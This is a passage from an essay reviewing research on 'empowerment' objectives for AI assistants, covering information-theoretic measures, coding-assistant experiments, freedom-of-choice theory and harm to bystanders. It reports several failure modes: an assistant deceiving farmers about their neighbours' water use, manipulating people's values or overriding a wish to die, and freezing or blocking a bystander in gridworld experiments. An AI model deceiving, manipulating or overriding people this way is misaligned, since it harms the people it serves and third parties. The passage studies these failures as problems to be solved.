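2. It takes one recorded moment, including the person's action, and mixes the state that really followed some time later with later states from other moments. A neural network learns to pick out the real one.
3. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
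4. The difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much the person's action affected the future. The assistant receives this difference as its reward.

Suppose the probability that a pot of soup will be ready later is 0.8 given what a cook has just done, but 0.2 without knowing what the cook did. The ratio is 4, so the action carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about that result. Averaging this value over many moments gives the estimate of effective empowerment, which can be computed without knowing whether the cook wanted soup.

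### When more empowerment means more reward

Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem linking effective empowerment to how well people do by their own lights. They describe it as the first formal link of this kind. In simplified notation, it is

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

Here E is effective empowerment, *e* is the constant 2.718…, and J is a person's average reward across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β is how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones. Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (*e* / β) × √E, so effective empowerment puts a lower bound on average reward. Because of the square root, quadrupling effective empowerment only doubles that bound.

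The proof relies on a person's goal being the only lasting link between their action now and the distant future. If the world has no dead ends, the effects of their present position eventually fade, but their goal continues to shape what they do. An action can therefore carry no more information about the distant future than it carries about the goal. People reveal their goals through their choices only to the extent that some choices serve those goals better than others. So if actions carry a lot of information, something of value to the person must be at stake, and the proof turns this into a minimum level of reward. This minimum is lower for people with a high β, because a very consistent person reveals their goal even when little is at stake.

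The theorem holds only when the system looks far enough ahead, and it needs two main assumptions. The first, skill coverage, is that every state of the world is equally likely to be the person's goal. Real goals are not equally likely. Most arrangements of the water behind a dam are useless, while a few matter to thousands of people. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer would need some knowledge of people's goals, which the method was meant to work without.

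The second assumption, ergodicity, is that every state remains reachable given enough time. This rules out permanent losses such as a death or the extinction of a fish species. Even when both assumptions hold, J is an average over all possible goals, so an assistant can raise the lower bound on J while making one person's actual goal harder to reach. The theorem gives a reason to think empowerment is connected to what people want, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular user will benefit.

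### Cooking with a simulated partner

Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving dishes. A program trained to imitate human play stood in for the person. The researchers compared their method with Du and colleagues' measure of spread, with an assistant that inferred the person's rewards, and with one that acted at random.

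| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Spread of outcomes (Du and colleagues) | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method had the best score in every kitchen, though random actions (last column) put its lead at about 21%, 40% and 32%. Random actions did roughly as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third. In the cramped room, the older measure of spread scored less than a tenth as much as random actions, perhaps because an assistant can easily get in the way there. That measure had helped people land a spacecraft but did badly in this more complicated setting, so the benefits of empowerment depend heavily on how well the software estimates it.

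In one recorded game, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and a helper that aimed only to finish dishes might well have gone there first. The assistant chose the person's pot because this gave the person's action a larger effect.

No real people took part in these experiments. Human players might get annoyed with an assistant that waits for them, or change how they play once they understand what it is doing. The method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which is much harder in a home or office than in a game. It also assumes a single person, but *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that empowers one user may leave a bystander with fewer options.

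### A coding assistant that stops at the interesting part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large language models. Its assistant, Empower, suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types. Many such assistants suggest a long block that begins well but then relies on a wrong assumption, and a programmer who accepts it has to spend time repairing it. Empower tries to write only the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

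Predictability is linked to empowerment because predictable text carries little information. If everyone would write the same next line, a programmer who types it has no influence over how the program turns out. An assistant can write that line for her so that she sooner reaches a point where her choice matters.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. To train Empower, the software takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point and finds the longest continuation that satisfies

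−log₂(probability of the whole continuation) < η

where η is a threshold in bits. The assistant then learns to suggest that continuation and stop. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4.

| Tokens written | Probability of the whole continuation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.308 | 1.70 |

The continuation stops after two tokens with a threshold of 0.32 bits but includes all four with 4 bits, because that threshold allows any continuation with a probability above one in sixteen.

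The rule is a rough guide to where the real decisions are. Bits add up, so a run of tokens that are each 99% certain reaches the 0.32-bit limit after 22 tokens, even though none of them involves a real decision. The rule also doesn't separate important choices from trivial ones. Whether a programmer will call a variable "count" or "total" may be as hard to predict as which method she will use to solve the problem.

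Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant with a second language model playing the programmer, on 554 competition problems and with a threshold of 0.32 bits. In one set of tests, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with an Empower-trained version of Meta's Llama and 7.0% with the best of the other Llama assistants. The advantage was much smaller when a different model played the programmer and Qwen3-8B was the assistant. The programmer then solved 21.8% with Empower and 19.8% with the best alternative.

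They then recruited 18 people. Each participant spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants. One was Empower and the other was the same model without the special training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither participants nor researchers knew which assistant came first.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. They later deleted an average of 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.91 with the other assistant. They were also more likely to rate Empower's suggestions as more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

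The Empower assistant interrupted people less, making about 208 suggestions per person, with an average length of 44 characters, while the other assistant made about 333, with an average length of 82. Those figures imply that people accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. They seem to have liked an assistant that contributed slightly less and wasted less of their attention.

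This is encouraging for anyone who wants assistants to interrupt less, but it is weaker evidence that Empower leaves the important decisions to people. Participants used a version with a threshold of 4 bits, which Ellis and colleagues chose because people in a pilot study liked it. In the four-token example, that version also writes the last token, the only one in real doubt. The main result is also a preference, and Sharma and colleagues' findings are a reason not to treat preferences as proof that people have gained control.

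The study can't show whether anyone became a better programmer. Participants worked without help first, and nobody tested them alone afterwards. A later test would also have needed a new problem, since they had already spent almost an hour on the old one. An assistant that handles the routine parts might free people to practise harder ones, or it might leave them unable to write the routine parts themselves. Empower's objective gives both cases the same score as long as the assistant is there to write those parts.

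### Influence that doesn't help

All three methods rely on the hope that people who have more influence over the world will get more of what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, worked out how far that hope is justified. They proved a chain of inequalities, which in words is

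floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's actual behaviour ≤ empowerment

Goal attainment is how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have, if they pursued it. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happened. The third quantity resembles effective empowerment, and the last is channel capacity.

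The chain puts an upper bound on attainment. People need a good deal of empowerment to reliably achieve many different goals, but they can have a great deal of it and still be unable to achieve any of their own. Suppose an assistant can give the water board one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, one for each outcome the board might want, and gives 2 bits of empowerment. The second sets the coloured lights along the top of the dam in any of 1,024 patterns and gives 10 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would install the second panel, even though the board wants none of those patterns. The theorem about average reward avoids this case only by assuming that every state, including every pattern of lights, is equally likely to be somebody's goal.

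Measuring goal revelation instead would rule out the lights, which reveal nothing about what the board wants done with the water, but it could miss a loss of control. Suppose someone rewires the first panel so that the button for full reservoirs empties them and the button for flood space fills them, and swaps the other two as well. An observer who knew the wiring could still tell from the water what the board was trying to do, so the measure wouldn't change, even though the members would fail every time until they worked out the new wiring.

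The measures also disagree outside these extreme cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in randomly generated environments that excluded both problems. The scores tended to rise and fall together, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time. A very low empowerment score is still useful, because it proves that a person can't reliably achieve many different goals. A high score proves much less, so designers have more reason to treat a low score as a warning than to build an assistant that maximises empowerment.

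Some researchers, including Jobst Heitzig and his colleague Potham, have responded by measuring attainment directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that channel capacity ignores the limits of human rationality and offers no way to combine the power of several people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps channel capacity but lets designers specify which parts of the future count. In the board's case, they could include the water level and leave out the lights. That would fix the choice between the two panels, but somebody would first have to decide what the board has reason to control.

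## Which options count: the difficulty of defining empowerment

An assistant that widens people's options needs a way to decide what counts as an option and how much each one matters. Otherwise it might give the water board 1,024 patterns of coloured lights instead of four buttons that control the water. Economists and philosophers faced this problem long before such assistants existed, when they tried to measure freedom of choice.

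### Counting options

The simplest measure of freedom is the number of things a person can choose. It looks crude, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible rules lead straight to it. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, set out the rules, which in plain words are:

- Any two sets with a single option each give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
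- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom, and sets that were equal stay equal.

Anyone who accepts all three rules and ranks sets of options consistently has to judge freedom by counting options. Suppose one board can only fill its reservoirs and another can only feed its river. Neither has a choice, so they are equally free. If both gain the option of irrigation, they stay equal, so "reservoirs or irrigation" gives as much freedom as "river or irrigation". In the same way, irrigation alone equals flood space alone, and adding the river to both makes "river or irrigation" equal to "river or flood space". So "reservoirs or irrigation" equals "river or flood space", though the two pairs share no option. Repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size give equal freedom and that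 a larger set always gives more than a smaller one.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". Empowerment has the same weakness whenever actions work reliably, because log₂ *n* ranks sets of options in the same order as *n*.

One objection to counting options is that some are nearly identical. A commuter who can take only a red bus and one who can take only a train are equally free, because neither has a choice. If both can now also take a blue bus, the rule about adding options requires them to stay equally free, but one has two ways to travel and the other has two colours of bus. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how diverse and valuable the options are instead of how many there are. This is an improvement, but it requires a definition of diversity. Reservoirs that are 90% full and 91% full might be one option to an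 angler and two to an engineer who has to keep a town supplied with water through August.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he compares being allowed only to hop home from the office on one leg with being allowed only to walk home normally. Each leaves him one option, so counting gives both the same score, which Sen thought absurd.

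If the person's own preferences decide which options count, though, an assistant has to learn those preferences, and designers turned to empowerment to avoid that. The economists Jones and Sugden suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the same position. An option then adds to freedom only if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else available. This test excludes hopping and presumably most of the light patterns.

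Jones and Sugden's idea conflicts with the rule that all single options give equal freedom. On their view, adding walking to hopping increases freedom because reasonable people would walk, but adding hopping to walking changes nothing because nobody reasonable would hop. Having both options therefore gives more freedom than having only hopping, and the same freedom as having only walking. It follows that walking alone gives more freedom than hopping alone, which the rule forbids. Sen would drop the rule, and that seems right. The drawback is that a measure of freedom then also measures how good people's options are, even for people who have no choice.

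Sugden also noticed that adding a better option can leave people with less to decide. Someone may have to think hard about three options when none is clearly best, but not if a fourth is obviously better than the rest. John Stuart Mill valued choice partly because choosing develops a person's faculties. By that standard, an assistant that always finds the obvious best plan makes choosing less valuable, even as it adds to people's options.

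### Who writes the list

Sen's broader answer was the capability approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also developed. It assesses how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first has the option to eat. Neither income nor a record of what each person ate captures this difference.

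The coloured lights pose little difficulty for the capability approach, because hardly anyone's life goes better for having 1,024 patterns to choose from. But using the approach requires a view about which capabilities matter. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, play and control over one's surroundings. Sen resisted a single fixed list and wanted societies to decide through public discussion.

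Alex John London and Hoda Heidari have applied the capability approach to AI. Heitzig and Potham (2025) argue in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an AI system would need a deep understanding of what human activities mean, and that the list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. Compiling it may be even harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a government, because the same assistant serves people in many countries who have never discussed the list together.

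A short list is easier to defend as a minimum than as something to maximise. People who disagree about whether music matters more than sport can still agree that everyone should be able to get clean water and see a doctor. An assistant could check that its help never takes anyone below that minimum, and leave the rest to the person it serves. This limits the damage a bad list can do, but it doesn't help decide which of two harmless plans empowers someone more.

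### Options that people give up on purpose

Couples who have a child usually know that for years they will have less money, less sleep and fewer free evenings. An assistant that tried to keep their options open might steer them away from having one. People also get married, take religious vows and buy houses, all of which close off other possibilities.

The problem remains when we measure effective empowerment, which is based on how people actually behave. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up people's influence over time, so the assistant still has a reason to steer them away from choices that would reduce their influence later.

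An assistant that tries to increase someone's options can get in their way. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell on the online forum LessWrong, describes a maze experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the number of places another player could reach. The player wanted a reward at the end of a tunnel. The assistant blocked the entrance when it planned only a short way ahead, because a player inside a tunnel has few places to go. It got out of the way when it planned far enough ahead.

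Cannell proposes looking further ahead. That would also help with the spacecraft copilot that hovered instead of landing, because a hovering craft eventually runs out of fuel and crashes. But a reader replied that looking very far ahead creates the opposite problem, because an assistant trying to preserve your options in forty years may discourage you from ever spending money. No time horizon obviously avoids both problems.

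Cannell also argues that people who seem to give up power are mostly exchanging one kind for another. For example, spending money on an evening with friends strengthens friendships, which are also a form of influence. Cannell accepts that some pleasures don't fit, such as an expensive meal eaten alone at home, and would have the AI learn human values for short-term choices like these. These exceptions explain the "almost" in the title. But if friendship, a good story and a child all count as power, then "people want power" comes close to meaning that people want what they want, and no longer helps a designer decide what to measure.

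A more promising approach is to treat commitment as one of the options. A couple who can have a child have more options than a couple who can't, so an assistant should protect that option. The conflict arises only if the assistant also scores the couple lower after they have the child, because they then have fewer options. A designer could tell it to ignore what happens after a free choice, but it would then have no reason to warn anyone about an addictive drug. Addiction and parenthood both reduce a person's options, and an assistant can't work out from the number left which of them the person will be glad of.

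### Power to do what?

An AI with almost any long-term aim, such as making paperclips, may seek money and influence for itself, a danger researchers call instrumental convergence. Cannell's main argument is that an AI seeking these things for people instead would help them whatever their aims were, so it wouldn't need a detailed model of human values.

Suppose V*ₜ* is how good the world is at time *t* by a person's own lights, and P*ₜ* is how much power the person has. A planner might maximise either of these sums:

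V₀ + βV₁ + β²V₂ + … or P₀ + βP₁ + β²P₂ + …

Here β is the weight given to each period compared with the one before, and is unrelated to the β that measures how consistently people choose. Cannell expects the best plans for the two sums to become nearly the same as β approaches 1. When the distant future matters almost as much as today, it is better to build up resources first, whatever they will be used for.

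The writer Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. For example, two people might save the same amount every month for twenty years, one to buy a house and the other to have a large bank balance. Their plans are identical until the first buys the house, and an adviser who cares only about the balance will object to the purchase.

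Cannell grants that a pure empowerment objective favours saving and investing over spending, and suggests adjusting β to match how much people care about the future. That helps, but it requires information about what people want, and β would have to differ between a student and a retired couple.

A person can also have what they want without any power. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, give the examples of a slave with a benevolent master and a citizen who can't vote but happens to agree with the majority. They then prove when more freedom does guarantee better results, for group decision rules under which nobody gains by misstating their wishes. A person's menu is the set of results they could obtain by stating different wishes, given what everyone else has said. If any available result might be somebody's favourite, one set of rules serves a person at least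 as well as another in every case if and only if their menu under the first always contains everything on their menu under the second.

This result supports empowerment only if the larger menu includes everything on the smaller one and the person gets the best option available. An assistant that maximises the number of options can break either condition. It breaks the first, for example, if it replaces four useful buttons with 1,024 useless ones.

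One of Cannell's readers gave a counterexample to the second. An assistant puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different universe, so the person's actions carry a great deal of information about the future, but the person can't tell which action leads to a universe worth living in.

The most serious disagreement in the comments was about a person who, after a long and full life, wants to end it. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so a system that maximised only that person's empowerment would always try to prevent it. Cannell accepts this and thinks any well-aligned AI would also try to prevent the death, because such wishes usually come from suffering that people would rather have relieved. That is a strong reason to offer help and treatment, but it is less convincing for a dying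 patient whose pain no treatment can relieve, and another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. The reader who raised the case also objected more broadly that people shouldn't have to negotiate with a machine to become even slightly less powerful.

### A fence at the top of the stairs

A fence at the top of the stairs stops a toddler from going down. The toddler doesn't know that falls can injure, so to them the fence only removes an option. A parent knows that a bad fall could disable or kill the child, which would remove far more options. An assistant should therefore measure the child's options using an accurate picture of the world, even if the child doesn't share it.

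The assistant needs to predict the toddler's mistakes as well as have an accurate picture of the stairs. If it assumed that the toddler always acted sensibly, it would expect a careful climb down and might remove the fence. Some critics think that predicting mistakes brings back one of the hardest problems in alignment, modelling how human behaviour departs from what people really want. A defender of empowerment can answer that the assistant only needs to predict that toddlers fall, not explain why.

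The defender is right about toddlers on stairs, but the answer works less well for adults, because it is often unclear whether an adult's unusual choice is a mistake. Suppose the board decides to empty a reservoir in May, and its AI system predicts a shortage in July. The board may have overlooked the forecast, or it may have decided that inspecting a cracked wall is worth the shortage. A system that treats the board like a toddler will block a decision that the board is entitled to make.

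A measure of empowerment that counts every possible action overstates people's power, because it ignores what they know. Cannell points out that you could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency right now by typing the right sequence of characters. Such a measure counts that money as within your reach, even though in practice nobody can work out the sequence.

The fence and cryptocurrency examples together suggest using the person's own beliefs to predict what they will do, and the assistant's better information to predict what will happen as a result. Heitzig and Potham build their measure this way. Their system first estimates how a person would act given their own view of the situation, then calculates the chance of success from its own best information.

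### Changing the person to raise the score

The assistant could also change people themselves, not just the world around them. Someone who cares only about gaining power will probably end up with more of it than someone who wants to paint or look after grandchildren. One of Cannell's readers compared people's values to rivers that start in different places and all run into the same ocean. An AI that wanted people to be powerful might persuade or alter them until they all wanted power and had lost their original values.

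Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could make people rich more efficiently by earning the money itself than by turning them into better earners. Cannell's second reply is that the AI has to preserve people's identities, because otherwise it would be increasing somebody else's power. The first reply addresses how people get money but not how they spend it, since an AI could still talk even a very rich person out of buying things. The second limits how far the AI may change someone, but gives it no reason to stay well short of that limit. Cannell also says it would be easy to use clever words to nudge people towards greater future power, which makes the worry harder to dismiss.

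An assistant might instead change people's beliefs. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper, Heitzig and Potham concede that their objective could sometimes reward deception. In a drought, for example, each farmer might take a fair share of water if the others do, but rush to take more if the others seem greedy. If most of them are about to take too much, the assistant could falsely tell everyone that their neighbours are holding back. The farmers would believe it and hold back too, so the water would last and everyone could achieve more.

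Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the system itself predicts. The assistant would then do better by sharing its predictions. The farmers might have lost their crops as a result, but a population that trusts an AI's false reports has lost a kind of control that counting attainable outcomes cannot measure.

### Measuring which goals people can attain

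Heitzig and Potham's main fix is to measure whether people can get what they might want, rather than how much difference their actions make. In their theory, a goal is a set of situations that would satisfy somebody, such as all those in which the reservoirs are full. The system considers a wide range of goals and estimates how likely a person would be to attain each one if they wanted it. It doesn't try to find out which goal the person has.

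They call this likelihood goal-attainment capability, written C. For a goal *g*,

C(*g*) = 1 if *g* is already satisfied, and otherwise γ × the expected value of C(*g*) one step later

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that goals count for a little less the longer they take. If the person can no longer reach the goal, C is 0. Individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I = log₂ [C(*g*₁)² + C(*g*₂)² + C(*g*₃)² + …]

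Using the logarithm means that empowerment in separate areas of life can be added together. If the board can choose freely among 4 outcomes for its water and 8 for its electricity, it has 32 combinations, which is 2 bits for water plus 3 bits for electricity, or 5 bits in total.

The squares reward reliability. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain gets 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals they pick gets 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits. Without the squares, both would score 1 bit. The axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* require only that the power be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical, as the board's four outcomes show. (The table ignores delay.)

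| The board's situation | C for each of the four goals | Sum of squares | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gets whichever outcome it chooses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The same outcome always happens | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance decides | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits | 0 bits |

Channel capacity, the older measure, gives a fixed outcome and a random one the same score, because the board's actions make no difference in either case. The new measure gives the random outcome a lower score. This is reasonable, since farmers who know that the valley will be dry every year can plan for it, for example by planting olives.

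The negative score comes from a simplified setting in which only the final outcomes count as goals. In the full theory, every situation, including the person's current one, must satisfy at least one possible goal, so power never falls below 0. If staying put counts as a fifth goal, the three scores become about 2.32, 1 and 0.32 bits, in the same order.

The encrypting box scores badly on this measure. If it offers 1,024 universes and the person can only guess which action leads to which, each C is 1/1,024. The total is then −10 bits in the simplified setting, compared with a channel capacity of +10 bits. A control panel with the wrong labels also scores badly until people learn what each button does. The assistant therefore has a reason to label its buttons correctly, and Heitzig and Potham prove that in a simple case it does best by committing in advance to respond predictably.

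### When six options are better than twenty

Because C depends on how people really behave, it can fall when they have too much to choose from. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks from *k* options, one of which is what they want. The chance of picking it is

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1)

where β is again how consistently the person picks better options over worse ones. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. With β = 2, the formula gives these results:

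| Number of options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

An assistant that maximised channel capacity would keep adding options forever, but one that maximised individual power would stop at about six, because this person is hardly better off with twenty options than with two.

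The best number of options is roughly *e*^β − 1, which is about 2 when β is 1 and about 19 when β is 3. A small error in judging how well somebody chooses could therefore lead the assistant to hide most of the options they could have handled. The model also treats every extra option as equally distracting. A good library catalogue lets people find one book among a million, so an assistant that organised the options well might not need to remove any. Heitzig and Potham note that if β can vary with the situation, the system has a reason to bring about situations in which people choose better.

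The same approach gives an assistant a reason to check instructions. Suppose a person wants either A or B but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, C is about 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, C rises to about 0.96. Asking twice gives slightly less, because it takes longer and people also make mistakes when confirming, so the assistant should ask once and then obey.

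This partly answers the worry about commitments. An irreversible choice can be somebody's goal, and an assistant that never let people make one would give them a C of 0 for that goal. An assistant that asks first and then obeys protects people from slips while still letting them commit. But the full objective also counts the power people have later, so an assistant may still discourage a couple from having a child if it predicts that parenthood will reduce the number of goals they can attain.

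### What the new measure leaves to its designers

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles the encrypting box, the wrong labels and the endless menu better than channel capacity does. It does so by using a set of possible goals and a model of how people behave, neither of which channel capacity needs.

Choosing a set of goals settles many of the questions that divided the economists. If the set contains only the board's four water outcomes, the four buttons score 2 bits and the coloured lights score 0. If it also contains each of the 1,024 light patterns as a separate goal, the lights score higher again. The wording of the goals also affects the score. With four goals, losing the ability to make flood space lowers the board's score by 0.42 bits. If somebody splits "full reservoirs" into ten different water levels, the board has 13 goals and the same loss lowers its score by only 0.12 bits, though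 the flood would be just as bad.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that people could specify the goals badly or manipulate them. They consider avoiding the choice by making every possible state of the world a goal, but then each pattern of lights would be a separate goal, which brings back the problem with counting. They also suggest drawing possible goals from large language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about what people want. That would exclude most light patterns, but the list would then depend on what the training data happened to include, rather than on the discussion Sen wanted societies to have.

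The assistant could also give more weight to goals that a person is more likely to have, and update the weights as it observes the person. Heitzig and Potham see this as a middle way between empowerment and goal inference. It seems the most practical of these options. An assistant that has worked with the board for five years should know that its members care more about floods than about lights, while still allowing for a change of mind. But this approach brings back some of the errors that empowerment was supposed to prevent, such as concluding that people no longer want to do something when they have only lost the skill to do it.

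The model of behaviour matters just as much. Heitzig and Potham describe people as acting partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, with social norms shaping their expectations of others. The system has to estimate how much each of these factors influences each person. It will offer too many options and ask for too little confirmation if it overestimates someone's ability, and restrict adults as if they were children if it underestimates them. The model also affects how the system compares gains to different people and whether it would let people switch it off.

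A system under pressure to raise the score could do so by adopting a model in which people understand everything it tells them and can attain almost any goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns of this "wishful thinking" and calls for independent teams to try to break the whole approach. Its results so far are proofs and calculations about very small imaginary worlds. Outside such worlds, testing whether a model overestimates people's abilities requires observing what they can do.

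## Whose power is to grow

A manager's scheduling assistant can do its job perfectly and still leave her colleagues worse off. In an example from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms and the most convenient hours, which leaves her colleagues with fewer options and the manager with more. This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend it or know what the colleagues wanted. No measure of the manager's own power would detect the problem.

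### Helping one person at another's expense

A bystander is someone affected by an assistant that serves somebody else. Yang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, define the harm to a bystander as

loss = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting slightly less. The reference assistant works in the same place with the same people, and in the experiments it acts at random. If the loss is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The comparison is needed because someone stuck behind a wall has little power whatever the assistant does.

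Checking which outcomes remain possible for the bystander would miss some losses of power. If the assistant decides which room a colleague gets each day, she may still end up in any of them, but her choices no longer affect which one she gets.

Yang and colleagues also prove when a loss must occur. Some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant would, the bystander loses whenever

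extra harmful actions × smallest loss from each > largest gain from everything else the assistant does differently

If the assistant takes ten extra harmful actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, the bystander ends up at least half a bit worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it means that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do as well as on how crowded the place is.

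To see how often this happens, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds, each 5 by 5 squares. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, score a point and get a new goal, while walls and boxes block their way. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In each layout they tested one assistant trained to raise the user's empowerment and one that used goal inference. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with standard errors.

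| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

The choice of objective made no clear difference for the two weaker assistants. But when the assistant could freeze the bystander, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts under goal inference and 27% under empowerment.

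Yang and colleagues think this happened because the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. Its only objective was to get the user to the goal, and a frozen bystander can't get in the way. In the games they examined, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Better guesses about the user would not have prevented this, since an assistant with this objective could see the user's goal, according to the paper's appendix.

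The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone. It estimated the user's options by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so its plans already allowed for the movement. If that explanation is right, the bystander was protected partly by accident. An assistant that predicted the bystander's movements accurately might calculate that freezing the bystander helps the user. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the risks of goal inference than of the merits of empowerment.

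The other percentages are less alarming than they look because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the assistant were as likely to help the bystander as to hurt them, compared with acting at random, we would expect a rate of roughly 50%.

The bystanders also lost power in different ways. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The measure treats both as disempowerment, though most people would blame an assistant more for blocking someone's path than for failing to free them.

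An obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and otherwise had no significant effect. But the user reached fewer goals. A customer who noticed this might well switch to an assistant that ignored bystanders.

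The experiments show that this harm can happen, but not how common it is in offices or homes. The simulated people followed scripted shortest paths and never adapted, whereas a colleague who kept losing meeting rooms would complain to the manager. Each layout also started with the user boxed in, so the assistant could help only by rearranging the boxes.

### Adding up power across people

The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct weights. Heitzig and Potham derive a rule from assumptions about fairness. One is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should raise the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. Another is that some losses to one person should be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Their total, P, combines each person's individual power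 I, in bits:

P = −log₂ [2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …]

where ξ sets how strongly the rule dislikes inequality. A person's term in the sum shrinks as their power grows, so the least powerful people affect the total most. With ξ = 1, two people get these totals:

| Individual powers | Sum inside the brackets | Total power P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 | 0.68 |
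| 10 bits and 1 bit | 1/1,024 + 1/2 | 0.997 |

An assistant that raises its user from 2 bits to 3 while lowering a bystander from 2 to 1 therefore reduces the total, though a plain sum would stay at 4. Even if the user became almost all-powerful, the total would not return to 1 as long as the bystander had only 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use people's total power as a limit instead of a target. The manager's assistant could then serve her freely as long as it didn't reduce that total in the long run. This seems to suit a paid product better, although the assistant would still have to estimate the power of everyone it might affect.

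Adding people lowers the formula's score, because each extra person adds a term to the sum. Two people with 2 bits each give a score of 1, while four give a score of 0. Heitzig and Potham assume a fixed population, so the problem doesn't arise in their examples, but they expect difficulties with population ethics in larger settings. Any system that can influence how many people are born would need a different rule.

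### Protecting a person's last choice

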